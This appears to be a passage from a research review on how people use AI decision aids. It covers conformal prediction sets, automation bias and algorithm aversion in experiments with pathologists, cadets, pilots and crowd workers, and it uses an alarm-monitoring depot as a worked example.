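|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sets: people correct | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Shorter sets: right label on screen | – | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Longer sets: people correct | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |
| Longer sets: right label on screen | – | 10% | 20% | 90% |

The reversal depends largely on how often each display contained the right label. For the easy degraded images, the model's first answer was always right, so any additional labels were wrong and could only mislead people. For the hard images with shorter sets, the first answer was always wrong, and people who saw it did worse than people who saw no prediction, although both groups had the same search tool. The list of ten labels included the right one for six in ten of these images, and the prediction set included it for nine in ten, so people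 using either display could often find the right label there.

The length of the prediction sets doesn't fully explain the results. Half of the sets for easy degraded images averaged only five labels, yet people did better with the list of ten, which also always contained the right label. People given one or ten answers saw the model's score beside each label, while those given prediction sets saw only the order. A score of 90 per cent at the top of a list may have let people disregard the other entries. The trial didn't test sets with scores, so it can't show how well people would have done with them.

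On the hard images with longer sets, which averaged 91 labels, people shown the sets did about as well as people with no help. The single answer and the list of ten made people less accurate. The model was less certain about these images than about the hard images with shorter sets, but people without help were much more accurate on them, at 52.2 per cent against 23.6. A long set therefore doesn't always mean that the image is hard for a person. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold the model's answers in cases like these.

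People often missed the correct label when it was shown to them. On the hard degraded images with shorter sets, the set contained the right label 90 per cent of the time, but people were right only 45.1 per cent of the time. Even if all their right answers came from the set, they picked the right label from at most about half of the sets that contained it. When people answered wrongly on the normal photographs, the set had contained the right label 60 per cent of the time, and the list of ten 80 per cent of the time. These two figures are partly a result of high coverage, because if the right label is nearly always shown, most mistakes must happen when it is there, but they still show that coverage alone doesn't prevent error.

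People with lists were also less likely to look elsewhere for an answer. On the four normal photographs, 90 per cent of those with sets and 95 per cent of those with ten answers took every answer from the screen, compared with 39 per cent of those with a single answer. A single wrong answer is often easy to recognise, which gives a person a reason to search, whereas a long list of wrong answers may contain one that looks plausible.

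These results don't give a monitoring centre a simple rule for choosing a display. The researchers sorted the images into easy and hard using the correct labels, which an operator doesn't have. Each group had only ten images, so a single image changes the coverage figures in the table by ten percentage points. The added blur and snow violated the condition for the coverage guarantee, and the sets kept their high coverage only because they grew longer. If the sets had lost coverage, as sets did for some categories in Sharma and Dutta's tests on sketches, they would presumably have helped less.

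Asking users also wouldn't settle the matter, because the amounts they would pay for help hardly reflected which kind had worked best. At the end of the trial, participants said how much of their earnings they would give up to have the same kind of help again. They offered an average of 1.84 dollars for ten answers, 1.78 for a set and 1.70 for one answer. All three groups overvalued the help, since each kind had raised their expected bonus by a dollar or less.

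### Forbidding answers outside the list

If people overlook correct answers on the list, one remedy is to restrict their choice to the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people, who sorted photographs into 16 categories. In the strict version, participants had to choose a label from the prediction set. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and choose any label. Working alone, people were right 76.0 per cent of the time and the model 84.8 per cent. The strict version produced higher accuracy than the lenient one across the whole range of useful coverage levels.

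A simple sum shows when a ban can help. If *c* is the coverage,

accuracy = *c* × (share right when the truth is on the list) + (1 − *c*) × (share right when it isn't).

If people are banned from choosing labels outside the list, they can't be right when the true label is missing from it. They may be right more often when the list contains the true label, because they can't reject the list and choose something else. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) explain the result this way in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*. When people had a free choice, they got fewer cases right by going outside a list that lacked the true label than they got wrong by going outside a list that contained it.

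Suppose the depot has 1,000 alarms a year and its lists have 95 per cent coverage, so 50 lists lack the true cause. An operator who is free to answer outside the list is right about 86 per cent of the other 950 alarms and 30 per cent of the 50, a total of 832. Banning answers outside the list raises the first figure to 90 per cent, which adds 38 correct answers, and lowers the second to zero, which removes 15, so the total rises to 855. If coverage were only 90 per cent and the operator could find the true cause for half of the alarms whose lists lacked it, she would be right about 824 alarms with a free choice and 810 under the ban.

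Counting correct answers ignores that some errors cost more than others. Suppose that three of the 15 alarms the operator could have judged correctly without the ban were intruders, and that the 38 extra correct answers all concerned foxes and workers. If a theft costs 10,000 euros and a guard visit 200, the ban would save at most 7,600 euros in wasted visits and lose 30,000 euros in thefts. A ban is most dangerous when the list tends to omit the rare cause, because an operator who can plainly see a man with bolt cutters would have to report a worker or a fox.

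Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also let the system learn the best coverage level from people's choices. A high level produces long lists that are hard to choose from, and a low level leaves out the right label too often. Testing every level separately would take many answers, so they assumed that a person who picks the right label from a long list would also have picked it from a shorter one that still contained it. Someone who picks the wrong label from a short list containing the right one would also have failed with a longer list. Each answer is then evidence about many levels, so the software can drop the poor ones sooner.

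Nobody can check that assumption directly, because the same person can't see the same picture afresh with two different lists. The researchers found that people were more accurate on average with shorter lists that contained the true answer, except on very easy images. The method also needs the true answer after each choice. At the depot, if the operator closes an alarm without sending anyone, its true cause often remains unknown.

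Even with the best coverage level, a prediction set may not be the list that gives the most correct answers. De Toni and colleagues show this with an example that fits the depot. Suppose the model correctly gives "worker" 40 per cent, "animal" 35 and "intruder" 25. The operator never confuses an animal with an intruder, but she mistakes either of them for a worker 40 per cent of the time. When the cause really is a worker, she picks at random. If she has to choose from the list, the results are:

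| List | Calculation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| worker | 0.40 × 1 | 40% |
| worker, animal | 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.6 | 41% |
| worker, animal, intruder | 0.40 × 0.33 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 | 49% |
| animal, intruder | 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 | 60% |

The best list leaves out the most likely cause, so conformal prediction, which normally adds candidates in order of their scores, can't produce it. The researchers prove that finding the best list generally takes a computer too long when there are many labels. They propose a faster method that builds lists from the model's probabilities and a record of which labels people confuse. In simulations, this method did better than conformal prediction.

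The example also shows what can go wrong when designers aim only for the highest number of correct answers. An operator with the 60 per cent list would mistake every worker for an animal or an intruder, and the depot would send guards out to its own staff.

A centre with several people on duty could also combine their choices. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, propose a method for choosing which people to consult about each case, based on which options each person has confused in the past and whether their first guess is in the prediction set. In simulations with recorded human labels, this worked better than picking people at random. The method assumes that people make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when several operators look at the same blurred picture.

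### Who benefits from the list

A list can improve accuracy on average and still do harm in some cases. In a second trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 600 people new tasks and looked at which cases the lists helped with. Participants identified people's occupations from photographs or short biographies, or the emotion in a recorded voice. The researchers grouped cases by the people in the material, such as younger and older people in the photographs, not by participant.

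The researchers compared ordinary prediction sets with sets that used a separate threshold for each group to give every group about the same coverage. On all three tasks in this trial, equal coverage, which many specialists regard as the fair choice, widened the gap between groups in how much the sets helped. With ordinary sets, the odds of a correct answer rose by 34 per cent for photographs of younger people and by 8 per cent for photographs of older people. With equal coverage, they rose by 37 per cent for younger people and fell by 9 per cent for older people, though that fall was small enough to be due to chance. If people without help were right 60 per cent of the time about both groups, the equal-coverage sets would take them to about 67 per cent for younger people and 58 per cent for older people.

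List length probably explains this. The model was worse at recognising the occupations of older people, so the system could raise their coverage only by adding more labels. On the photographs, equalising coverage reduced the largest coverage gap between age groups from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6, but increased the largest gap in average list length from 0.75 labels to 3.16. Across the tasks, differences in benefit went along with differences in length, not coverage. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend giving groups lists of similar length.

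At the depot, separate thresholds for clear and foggy weather would maintain coverage in fog but give the operator her longest lists when the pictures are worst. Lists of equal length would be easier to use but would leave out the true cause more often in fog. In the trial, every wrong label counted equally, whereas at the depot leaving "intruder" off the list can cost 10,000 euros and a longer list adds a few seconds. Equal coverage may still be better there, particularly if the system has only four causes to list.

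### What is the best way to use a list?

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that counting correct answers is a poor test of a decision, because it treats every mistake as equally serious and judges a choice by its outcome instead of by what the person could have known. If the depot's operator sends a guard because there is an 18 per cent chance of an intruder, and the guard finds a fox, the operator still made a good decision, but a trial that counted correct labels would mark "intruder" as an error.

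Their main criticism is that prediction sets themselves don't show how likely each entry is. A set of three causes might contain one near-certainty and two remote possibilities, or three equally likely causes. There is therefore no single best way to use a set, even for a perfectly logical person who only wants to keep the average loss down. With well-calibrated probabilities and no other information, the best method is clear, because an operator can work out the expected loss from each response and choose the response with the lowest.

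Suppose the software calculates tonight's probabilities from the earlier example but shows the operator only the set "animal, worker, intruder", with 90 per cent coverage. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways people might interpret such a set. One is to start from the base rates, divide 90 per cent among the listed causes in proportion to those rates, and leave 10 per cent for everything else. Another is to treat every listed cause as equally likely and ignore all others.

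| Source of the probabilities | Animal | Worker | Intruder | Sensor fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, hidden from the operator | 47% | 26% | 18% | 9% |
| Base rates within the set | 56.25% | 31.5% | 2.25% | 10% |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

The same list gives an intruder probability of 2.25 per cent if the operator uses base rates and 33 per cent if she gives each candidate an equal share. Both are above the 2 per cent at which a guard visit pays for itself, the first only just. When the guard is often late, the threshold is 4 per cent, so an operator who used base rates would not send the patrol and one who used equal shares would. The base-rate method also treats the coverage as the probability that this particular list is right, which is a mistake that is easy to miss.

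A cautious operator could ignore probabilities and prepare for the worst cause on the list. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this is the best policy for someone who knows only the list and its coverage and wants to limit the worst outcome. At the depot, the operator would send a guard whenever "intruder" is on the list, and only then. This policy is simple enough to use at 02:40, but the threshold for including a cause on the list then determines whether a guard is sent, and that threshold doesn't reflect the consequences of a wrong decision.

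People also differ in how well they can check the entries. Ding and colleagues simulated two extremes with their plant lists: an expert who always recognises the right name if it is on the list, and a guesser who picks a name at random. If the list contains the right name, its length makes no difference to the expert, but the guesser is right a third of the time with three names and about 3 per cent of the time with 30. The participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial were somewhere between these extremes, as is an operator who can recognise a fox on a clear night but not in fog.

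A centre could give its operators a firmer basis for judging alarms by recording what caused past ones. For the list "animal, worker, intruder", it could then show how often each cause had turned out to be true in past alarms with exactly that list. This is feasible at the depot, where four causes allow only 15 different lists, although it would take a long time to collect enough cases of the rarer lists. With the 1,000 labels in Zhang and colleagues' trial, most lists would never appear twice. The records would also duplicate information the software already has, and it would be easier to show the operator calibrated probabilities.

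The model's probabilities aren't enough when the operator knows something the model doesn't. A model may be perfectly calibrated on camera pictures and badge records, but it can't take into account a phone call from a worker who has forgotten his badge. After that call, 18 per cent is too high for "intruder" and 26 per cent too low for "worker". Hullman and colleagues point out that when the operator has no such information, a well-trained model can be expected to decide better alone, as it did on two of the three tasks in the 450-person trial. Information like the phone call is a good reason to keep an operator and to let her choose a cause that the list has left out.

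## How often do people follow a wrong machine assessment, and why?

Most research on people who follow wrong machine output has studied systems that give a single answer. Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, had people identify aircraft with an aid that was sometimes wrong. One group received status information about the aircraft, another received a recommendation and a third received both. When the aid was wrong, performance dropped least in the group that had only status information.

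A likely reason is that a person given information still has to interpret it, and may notice an error as she does. Suppose the depot's screen reads "warm shape, 1.7 metres tall" because the software has misjudged the size of a fox. The operator still has to decide what the shape is, so she looks at the picture and may recognise the fox. If the screen reads "send a guard", the software has already interpreted the picture and chosen the response, so she can act without looking at the picture or any status information shown with it. An assessment such as "person inside the fence" falls in between, because it interprets the picture but leaves her to choose the response.

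*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites later research with the same pattern, in which people tended to show more bias when an aid recommended a specific action than when it only supported the analysis. It also describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist instructed pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of these pilots, 75 per cent did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25 per cent shut down the wrong engine. The automated checklist therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the first group's errors, and the rest would probably have happened anyway.

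### Cadets and members of the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The public sample came from an earlier run of the same experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). For a fair comparison, the researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

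Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described on screen as either extensively tested or still in testing. They could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

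Automation bias was measured in the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0 per cent), and cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9 per cent). Both trial totals include trials in which the advice was right, so nobody could be misled. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

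The other published figures allow a rough estimate of the helpful switches. By design, about half of the advice was right, which makes about 796 trials for the public. People kept their answer in 718 of these, leaving about 80 in which they switched to the right answer, though chance could put the true number anywhere from about 40 to 120. The public therefore probably lost more right answers than they gained. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 30 helpful switches (roughly 5 to 50) against 20 harmful ones, so they could have gained or lost right answers overall.

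This result is weak evidence about the value of a real aid, because the advice was right only half the time. With two possible answers, that is no better than a coin toss, so anyone who could do the task at all had nothing to gain from the advice, though participants didn't know this. The cadets changed their answers more often when the screen described the source as well tested (8.5 per cent, against 4.6 per cent for a source still in testing), while the public switched at nearly the same rate for both (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The paper's summary table gives overall switching rates about twice as high, so the comparison is more reliable than the rates themselves. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' pattern as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was a sensible response to the description, although in this experiment the "tested" advice was wrong just as often.

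Military training may explain the cadets' lower rate, but the comparison can't establish that. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. The public's score was close to chance, and people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. The difference in rates remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the two groups also differed in nationality, and the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

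The experiment measured only commission errors, because people who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. Omission errors may be harder to catch. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, review 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In a set of visual search experiments included in the review, people found it harder to notice a target that the AI had missed than to reject a false alarm.

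### Pathologists and a wrong estimate

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts on a task from their own profession, estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. More than half of the experts had over 15 years of experience. Each expert judged 20 images alone and the same 20 two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI estimates came from a working model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

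Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side of that threshold as the true percentage. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7 per cent), an expert who had been right alone followed a wrong AI figure and became wrong. In 29 (5 per cent), an expert who had been wrong alone followed a right AI figure and became right. By this measure, following the AI led to a net loss of nine right answers, although the average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0.

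Both results can hold because one measures the size of an expert's error and the other measures whether she crosses the decision threshold. An expert who moves from 70 to 55 per cent when the truth is 50 has reduced her error by 15 points, but this doesn't count as a helpful switch because she stays on the same side of the threshold. If she moves from 27 to 23 when the truth is 26, her error grows by only two points, but she crosses the threshold. A laboratory that only has to decide whether to sequence a sample would care about the threshold, and a depot deciding whether to send a guard is in a similar position.

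The experts usually ended up near the midpoint between their own first estimate and the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues fitted an equation of the form

final estimate = constant + *a* × (own first estimate) + *b* × (AI estimate)

and found weights of 0.55 for the expert's estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. They then fitted it separately for cases in which the AI was closer to the truth than the expert had been and cases in which it was further away. The AI's weight was 0.74 in the first group and 0.30 in the second. Suppose an expert first says 20 per cent and then sees an AI figure of 40. If the truth is 38, the first equation puts her final answer at about 36. If the truth is 18, the second puts it at about 27, on the wrong side of the line.

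The experts therefore gave bad advice less weight but did not ignore it. Part of the difference between 0.74 and 0.30 would probably appear even if they couldn't tell good advice from bad. When the AI was closer to the truth, the expert's first estimate was often far off, so a second look alone would tend to move it toward the truth and the AI's answer. No group judged the images twice without the AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a second look from the effect of the advice. Some of the 38 harmful switches and 29 helpful ones might have happened without the advice.

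Other studies of medical experts report much larger effects. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti review, 27 radiologists read mammograms with scores they believed came from an AI. When the scores were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. Wrong automated diagnoses had a similar effect on 30 doctors reading heart traces. Accuracy dropped from about 85 to 42 per cent among those training as heart specialists and from 86 to 27 per cent among the others.

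Much of the gap between these figures and the pathologists' 7 per cent comes from what the researchers counted. The radiologists' lower figures cover only the cases with wrong scores, whereas the 7 per cent is a share of all estimates, including the many in which the AI was right. If an aid is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and people follow it in 70 per cent of those, they follow wrong advice in 7 per cent of all cases, and both figures are accurate.

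### The effect of time pressure

The pathologists judged half of the images in each round against a ten-second countdown.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without the AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Harmful switches | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
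| Weight of own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied so widely that the eight-point gap could easily be chance. There is better evidence that people gave more weight to the AI under time pressure. A second measure of reliance also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, and chance would not readily explain the increase.

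Relying more on the AI may have been sensible. The countdown made the experts' unaided estimates worse, and an expert who knows her own estimate has become less reliable should give more weight to another source. The countdown added 1.7 points to the average error without the AI and half a point with it, although this difference could be due to chance.

The stage at which people are short of time may matter as much as how little time they have. In a 40-person experiment covered in Romeo and Conti's review, people who had less time after seeing the AI's suggestion stayed closer to it, while those who had longer to look beforehand trusted their own judgment more. People were also better at resisting the suggestions on a spatial reasoning task than when estimating a number of objects. Of the earlier studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite, some found that people relied more on automation under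 time pressure, and others found that they relied on it less.

The experiment's countdown also differs from time pressure at work. A pathologist usually hurries because many samples are waiting, and the depot's operator because several sites have raised alarms at once. The operator can choose which alarm to spend an extra half-minute on, which participants in the experiment couldn't do.

### Trust, attention, effort and responsibility

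Suppose an operator closes an alarm because the screen reads "animal", although the picture shows a man with a bag. She may have seen the man but trusted the label because the software is usually right. She may have been watching another site. Perhaps she would have had to enlarge the picture to see him, and reading the label was quicker. Or she may have felt that the decision didn't rest on her alone, because the software, the supervisor and the security firm were also monitoring the site.

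These explanations correspond to too much trust, too little attention, saved effort and diffused responsibility, and the same closed alarm could result from any of them. Jovchevski and colleagues help to separate them by distinguishing weak from strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without checking contradicting evidence that is easy to reach. In strong automation bias, the person knows about the evidence and follows the machine anyway. Inattention and saved effort can explain the weak kind, but the strong kind suggests too much trust.

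Trust partly explains why people rely on machine advice. In a study of 223 dermatologists that Romeo and Conti review, trust accounted for up to 24.1 per cent of the variation in how much people relied on the system. What people say about their trust can also be a poor guide to what they do. Radiologists in another study rated AI advice as lower in quality than human advice but relied on it anyway. In a study at West Point, neither participants' attitudes towards AI nor their knowledge of it reliably predicted whether they would follow wrong advice.

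*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* found that, in its full sample of 9,000 people, those who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to the right balance. A little knowledge may give people confidence in the machine before they have learned how it fails. The West Point comparison was much smaller and covered only young people with some university education, so it could have missed this pattern.

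The bias towards following a machine occurs even when people have only one task, such as reading scans or heart traces, according to research that Jovchevski and colleagues cite. This suggests that divided attention is not the main cause, although it was the traditional explanation because early research studied pilots with many instruments to watch. People can also monitor a system well and still trust it too much. In an experiment with 40 people and a warning system that was right 70 per cent of the time, participants who believed the stakes were high monitored the system effectively under a heavy workload, but seeing its mistakes did not reduce their trust.

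The evidence that people follow wrong assessments to save effort is stronger, because researchers can vary the effort and keep everything else the same. In the experiment mentioned earlier, for example, extra work discouraged people from correcting wrong suggestions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants with a more favourable view of AI also made fewer corrections, so effort and trust both contributed. In maze experiments with 731 people, explanations from the AI reduced overreliance only under certain conditions. To explain this, the researchers suggested that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it.

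Participants' incentives also fit this explanation. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online marketplace workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none. The mammogram experiment is an exception, though its radiologists also had no patient waiting for the result.

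Diffused responsibility is the explanation with the least support. Romeo and Conti review a study in which 93 people chose job candidates. Participants checked the AI's output more thoroughly after learning that it could be wrong, but stressing their personal responsibility made no significant difference. However, a reminder of responsibility in an experiment puts less pressure on people than having to explain a theft to an employer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that appear to change the size of the bias.

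Two older findings suggest how trust and effort interact. In experiments by Skitka and colleagues, participants' belief that computers make better decisions than people strongly predicted whether they would follow a wrong recommendation when the contradicting information was easy to see. The same belief predicted errors only weakly when participants had to look for the information, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. If an operator sees a clear picture beside the wrong label "animal" and still accepts the label, the most likely reason is that she trusts the software. If the picture is two menus away, her trust may hardly matter, because she never opens the picture.

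Experience usually, but not always, protects people from following a wrong assessment. The pathologists with more years of practice gave the AI less weight, as did those who felt more confident in their unaided estimates. But experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. In a 1998 study, experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones, possibly because years of reliable automation had taught them to expect a warning when something was wrong.

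### Rejecting good advice

People also reject machine advice when it is right. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer one's own judgment even when evidence suggests the machine is more reliable. It often begins when someone sees the machine make a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

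The West Point study reports algorithm aversion in 45.1 per cent of the public's trials and 44.4 per cent of the cadets', and concludes that aversion is much more common than automation bias. These figures almost certainly overstate aversion, because the researchers counted every trial in which the advice was right and the participant didn't change her answer. Only about half the trials had right advice, so 45 per cent of all trials is about nine in ten of the trials with right advice. Many of these participants must have given the right answer from the start and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

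Better evidence comes from experiments that vary how well the advice fits what a person already thinks. Romeo and Conti discuss three studies that found no general automation bias, including one with 124 police officers. Participants accepted advice that matched their own judgment and were sceptical of the rest. In another of the three, on decisions about whether to keep teachers in their jobs, participants used the algorithm more to support a prejudice than as guidance. They were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one.

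Advice that confirms a mistake can do harm even when nobody changes their answer. If the depot's operator glances at a blurred shape, thinks "fox" and then reads the machine's assessment, "animal", she will probably stop looking, although one more replay might have shown her a man crouching. Neither the West Point experiment nor the pathology experiment would detect this error, because she kept her original answer.

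First impressions can lead people to rely on a system too much or too little. In a study of 116 people, those who saw the system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Experts reacted more strongly to early mistakes than novices did. If a monitoring centre installs new software during a week of storms, when it may make more mistakes, the most experienced operators may still be ignoring it months later.

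Rejecting a true alarm isn't always a sign of aversion, however. When most "intruder" alarms are false, as at the depot, an operator who can't see anything in the picture has good reason to doubt the alarm.

### When following the machine is reasonable

A person who follows a usually reliable machine will sometimes follow it into an error, even if she is using it as well as anyone could. Suppose that the depot's software only has to decide between "person" and "no person" and is right 90 per cent of the time. The operator alone is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 alarms, they would do as follows:

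| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 72 | 18 |
| Software wrong | 8 | 2 |

The operator and the software disagree about 26 of the 100 alarms, and the software is right about 18 of those. If she has no way to tell which 18, she does best by following the software every time. She then makes 18 helpful switches and eight harmful ones, and her accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent. Her rate of harmful switches, 8 per cent, is slightly higher than the pathologists', even though she has shown no bias.

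Similarly, averaging two equally accurate numerical estimates with unrelated errors gives a typical error about 29 per cent smaller than that of either estimate. The pathologists moved about halfway towards the AI's estimates on average, which Rosbach and colleagues note would generally be a rational use of independent, well-meant advice. They also note that people usually move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice. Moving halfway is too far only when the adviser is less accurate than the person being advised.

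The calculation changes when the operator can tell that a case is unusual. On a clear night she might be right 98 per cent of the time, while the software is still right 90 per cent of the time. When they disagree, she is right about 84 per cent of the time, so following the software would be a mistake. An operator who defers to the machine in cases like this, despite having better evidence, is showing bias.

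An operator can reasonably skip checking the machine's assessment when another alarm is more urgent. Suppose one in 500 alarms labelled "animal" is really an intruder, and a theft would cost 10,000 euros. The expected loss from leaving an "animal" alarm unchecked is then 20 euros. Half a minute of the operator's time costs much less, so on a quiet night she should check it. But if an alarm at another site has an 18 per cent chance of being an intruder, with the same amount at stake, the expected loss there is 1,800 euros, and she should leave the "animal" alarm for later.

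Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error counts as automation bias only if evidence contradicting the machine was accessible at the time. An investigator therefore needs to know what other evidence the operator had when she followed a wrong assessment. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be biased if the instruments showed a visible discrepancy, but is merely unlucky if there was no sign of trouble. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload, since whoever set the workload is then at fault.

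What people would have done without the machine, or with the same advice from a person, also matters. The 1992 cockpit study is persuasive because pilots with a traditional checklist made the error much less often. The West Point study offers less support for a bias specific to machines, and much of what looks like deference to a machine may be the ordinary influence of a second opinion. Members of the public changed their answers 12.1 per cent of the time after advice from an AI and 11.1 per cent after advice from a human analyst. For the cadets, the figures were 6.5 and 6.1 per cent. Chance could explain the difference within each group, but not the difference in the full sample of 9,000.

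## How do the order and contents of a list affect professional judgment?

A candidate list might stop professionals from following a wrong machine answer, or they might follow the first entry instead. Experiments with fingerprint examiners suggest that order influences judgment somewhat, though less than one might expect. The contents of the list probably matter more. Passport officers made mistakes on about half of their lists, even though the order was random, because the wrong faces looked so much like the right one. An older experiment with airline pilots helps explain how people can stick with a first suggestion even when they look at alternatives.

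### Airline pilots and a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a planning program and four flights with bad weather ahead, to learn when computer suggestions help and when they do harm. The pilots came from eight airlines and had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describe an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. The figures below are for the pilots. The program recommended routes rather than assessments, but an early assessment could cut short a person's own search in the same way.

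Ten pilots used each of three versions of a route-planning program. In the first, the pilot sketched a route on a map, point by point, and the program calculated the fuel and arrival time. In the second, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The third version had both tools and immediately displayed a suggested route, chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain.

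On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the automatic suggestion was poor. Thunderstorms were scattered along the way, and the program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could have merged. A western route was better, and the program would suggest it if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically.

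Smith, McCoy and colleagues conclude in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. Ten pilots per group are too few to establish that, because a gap at least as large as four pilots against one would occur about 30 per cent of the time even if the designs had no effect.

The pilots' reasoning is more informative, because they thought aloud as they worked. Several of those who accepted the automatic suggestion had first worked out the western route, but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then went back to the program's eastern route because they had no other, without asking what would happen on it if the storms moved. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

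Adding a second candidate helps only if people examine the first as strictly as the second. Suppose a depot's screen lists "animal", "worker" and "intruder" as possible explanations for a shape. The operator rules out "intruder" because she can't see any tools and "worker" because nobody has used a badge. That leaves "animal", but she hasn't checked whether the shape looks like one.

### Did the suggestions narrow the search?

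The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group worked out routes in more than one direction, such as north and south of a storm.

| Flight | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 6 | 5 | 9 |

On the first two flights, pilots with suggestions explored less than those without. On the last two, pilots with automatic suggestions explored more than anyone else, though the difference on the fourth flight could easily be due to chance. The count may overstate how much they explored, because they started with a complete route on the screen and needed only one more in another direction. All the pilots also took the flights in the same order, so growing familiarity with the program may have contributed to the change.

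The first flight shows most clearly how a suggestion can narrow thinking. All 30 pilots went north of the storm, and nine out of ten in each group with suggestions took the program's route, which passed close to it. Only two of the sketchers chose that route, while six stayed further north. To sketch a route, a pilot had to enlarge the map at the point where he could turn towards his destination. There he saw how near the storm would be and began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Most of the other pilots looked at the suggested route on a map of the whole country and decided it was fine.

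Layton and colleagues considered both routes reasonable, so the pilots who received suggestions made no mistake on that flight. But those pilots had thought less about the uncertainty of the forecast, which they needed to consider on the third flight.

Withholding suggestions caused other problems. On the second flight, four of the ten sketchers chose a southern route that used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three sketchers had never looked at the winds. On the third flight, one sketcher went all the way round the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route would have. Another chose the poor eastern route the program suggested to others. He had built it one point at a time, avoiding the nearest storm at each step, and never compared the two directions as a whole.

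The researchers proposed that the program should show the best route in each direction, so that the pilot would have to study the weather to choose between them. They hadn't tested this. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the suggested routes and miss a better one, or fail to notice that a suggestion was poor.

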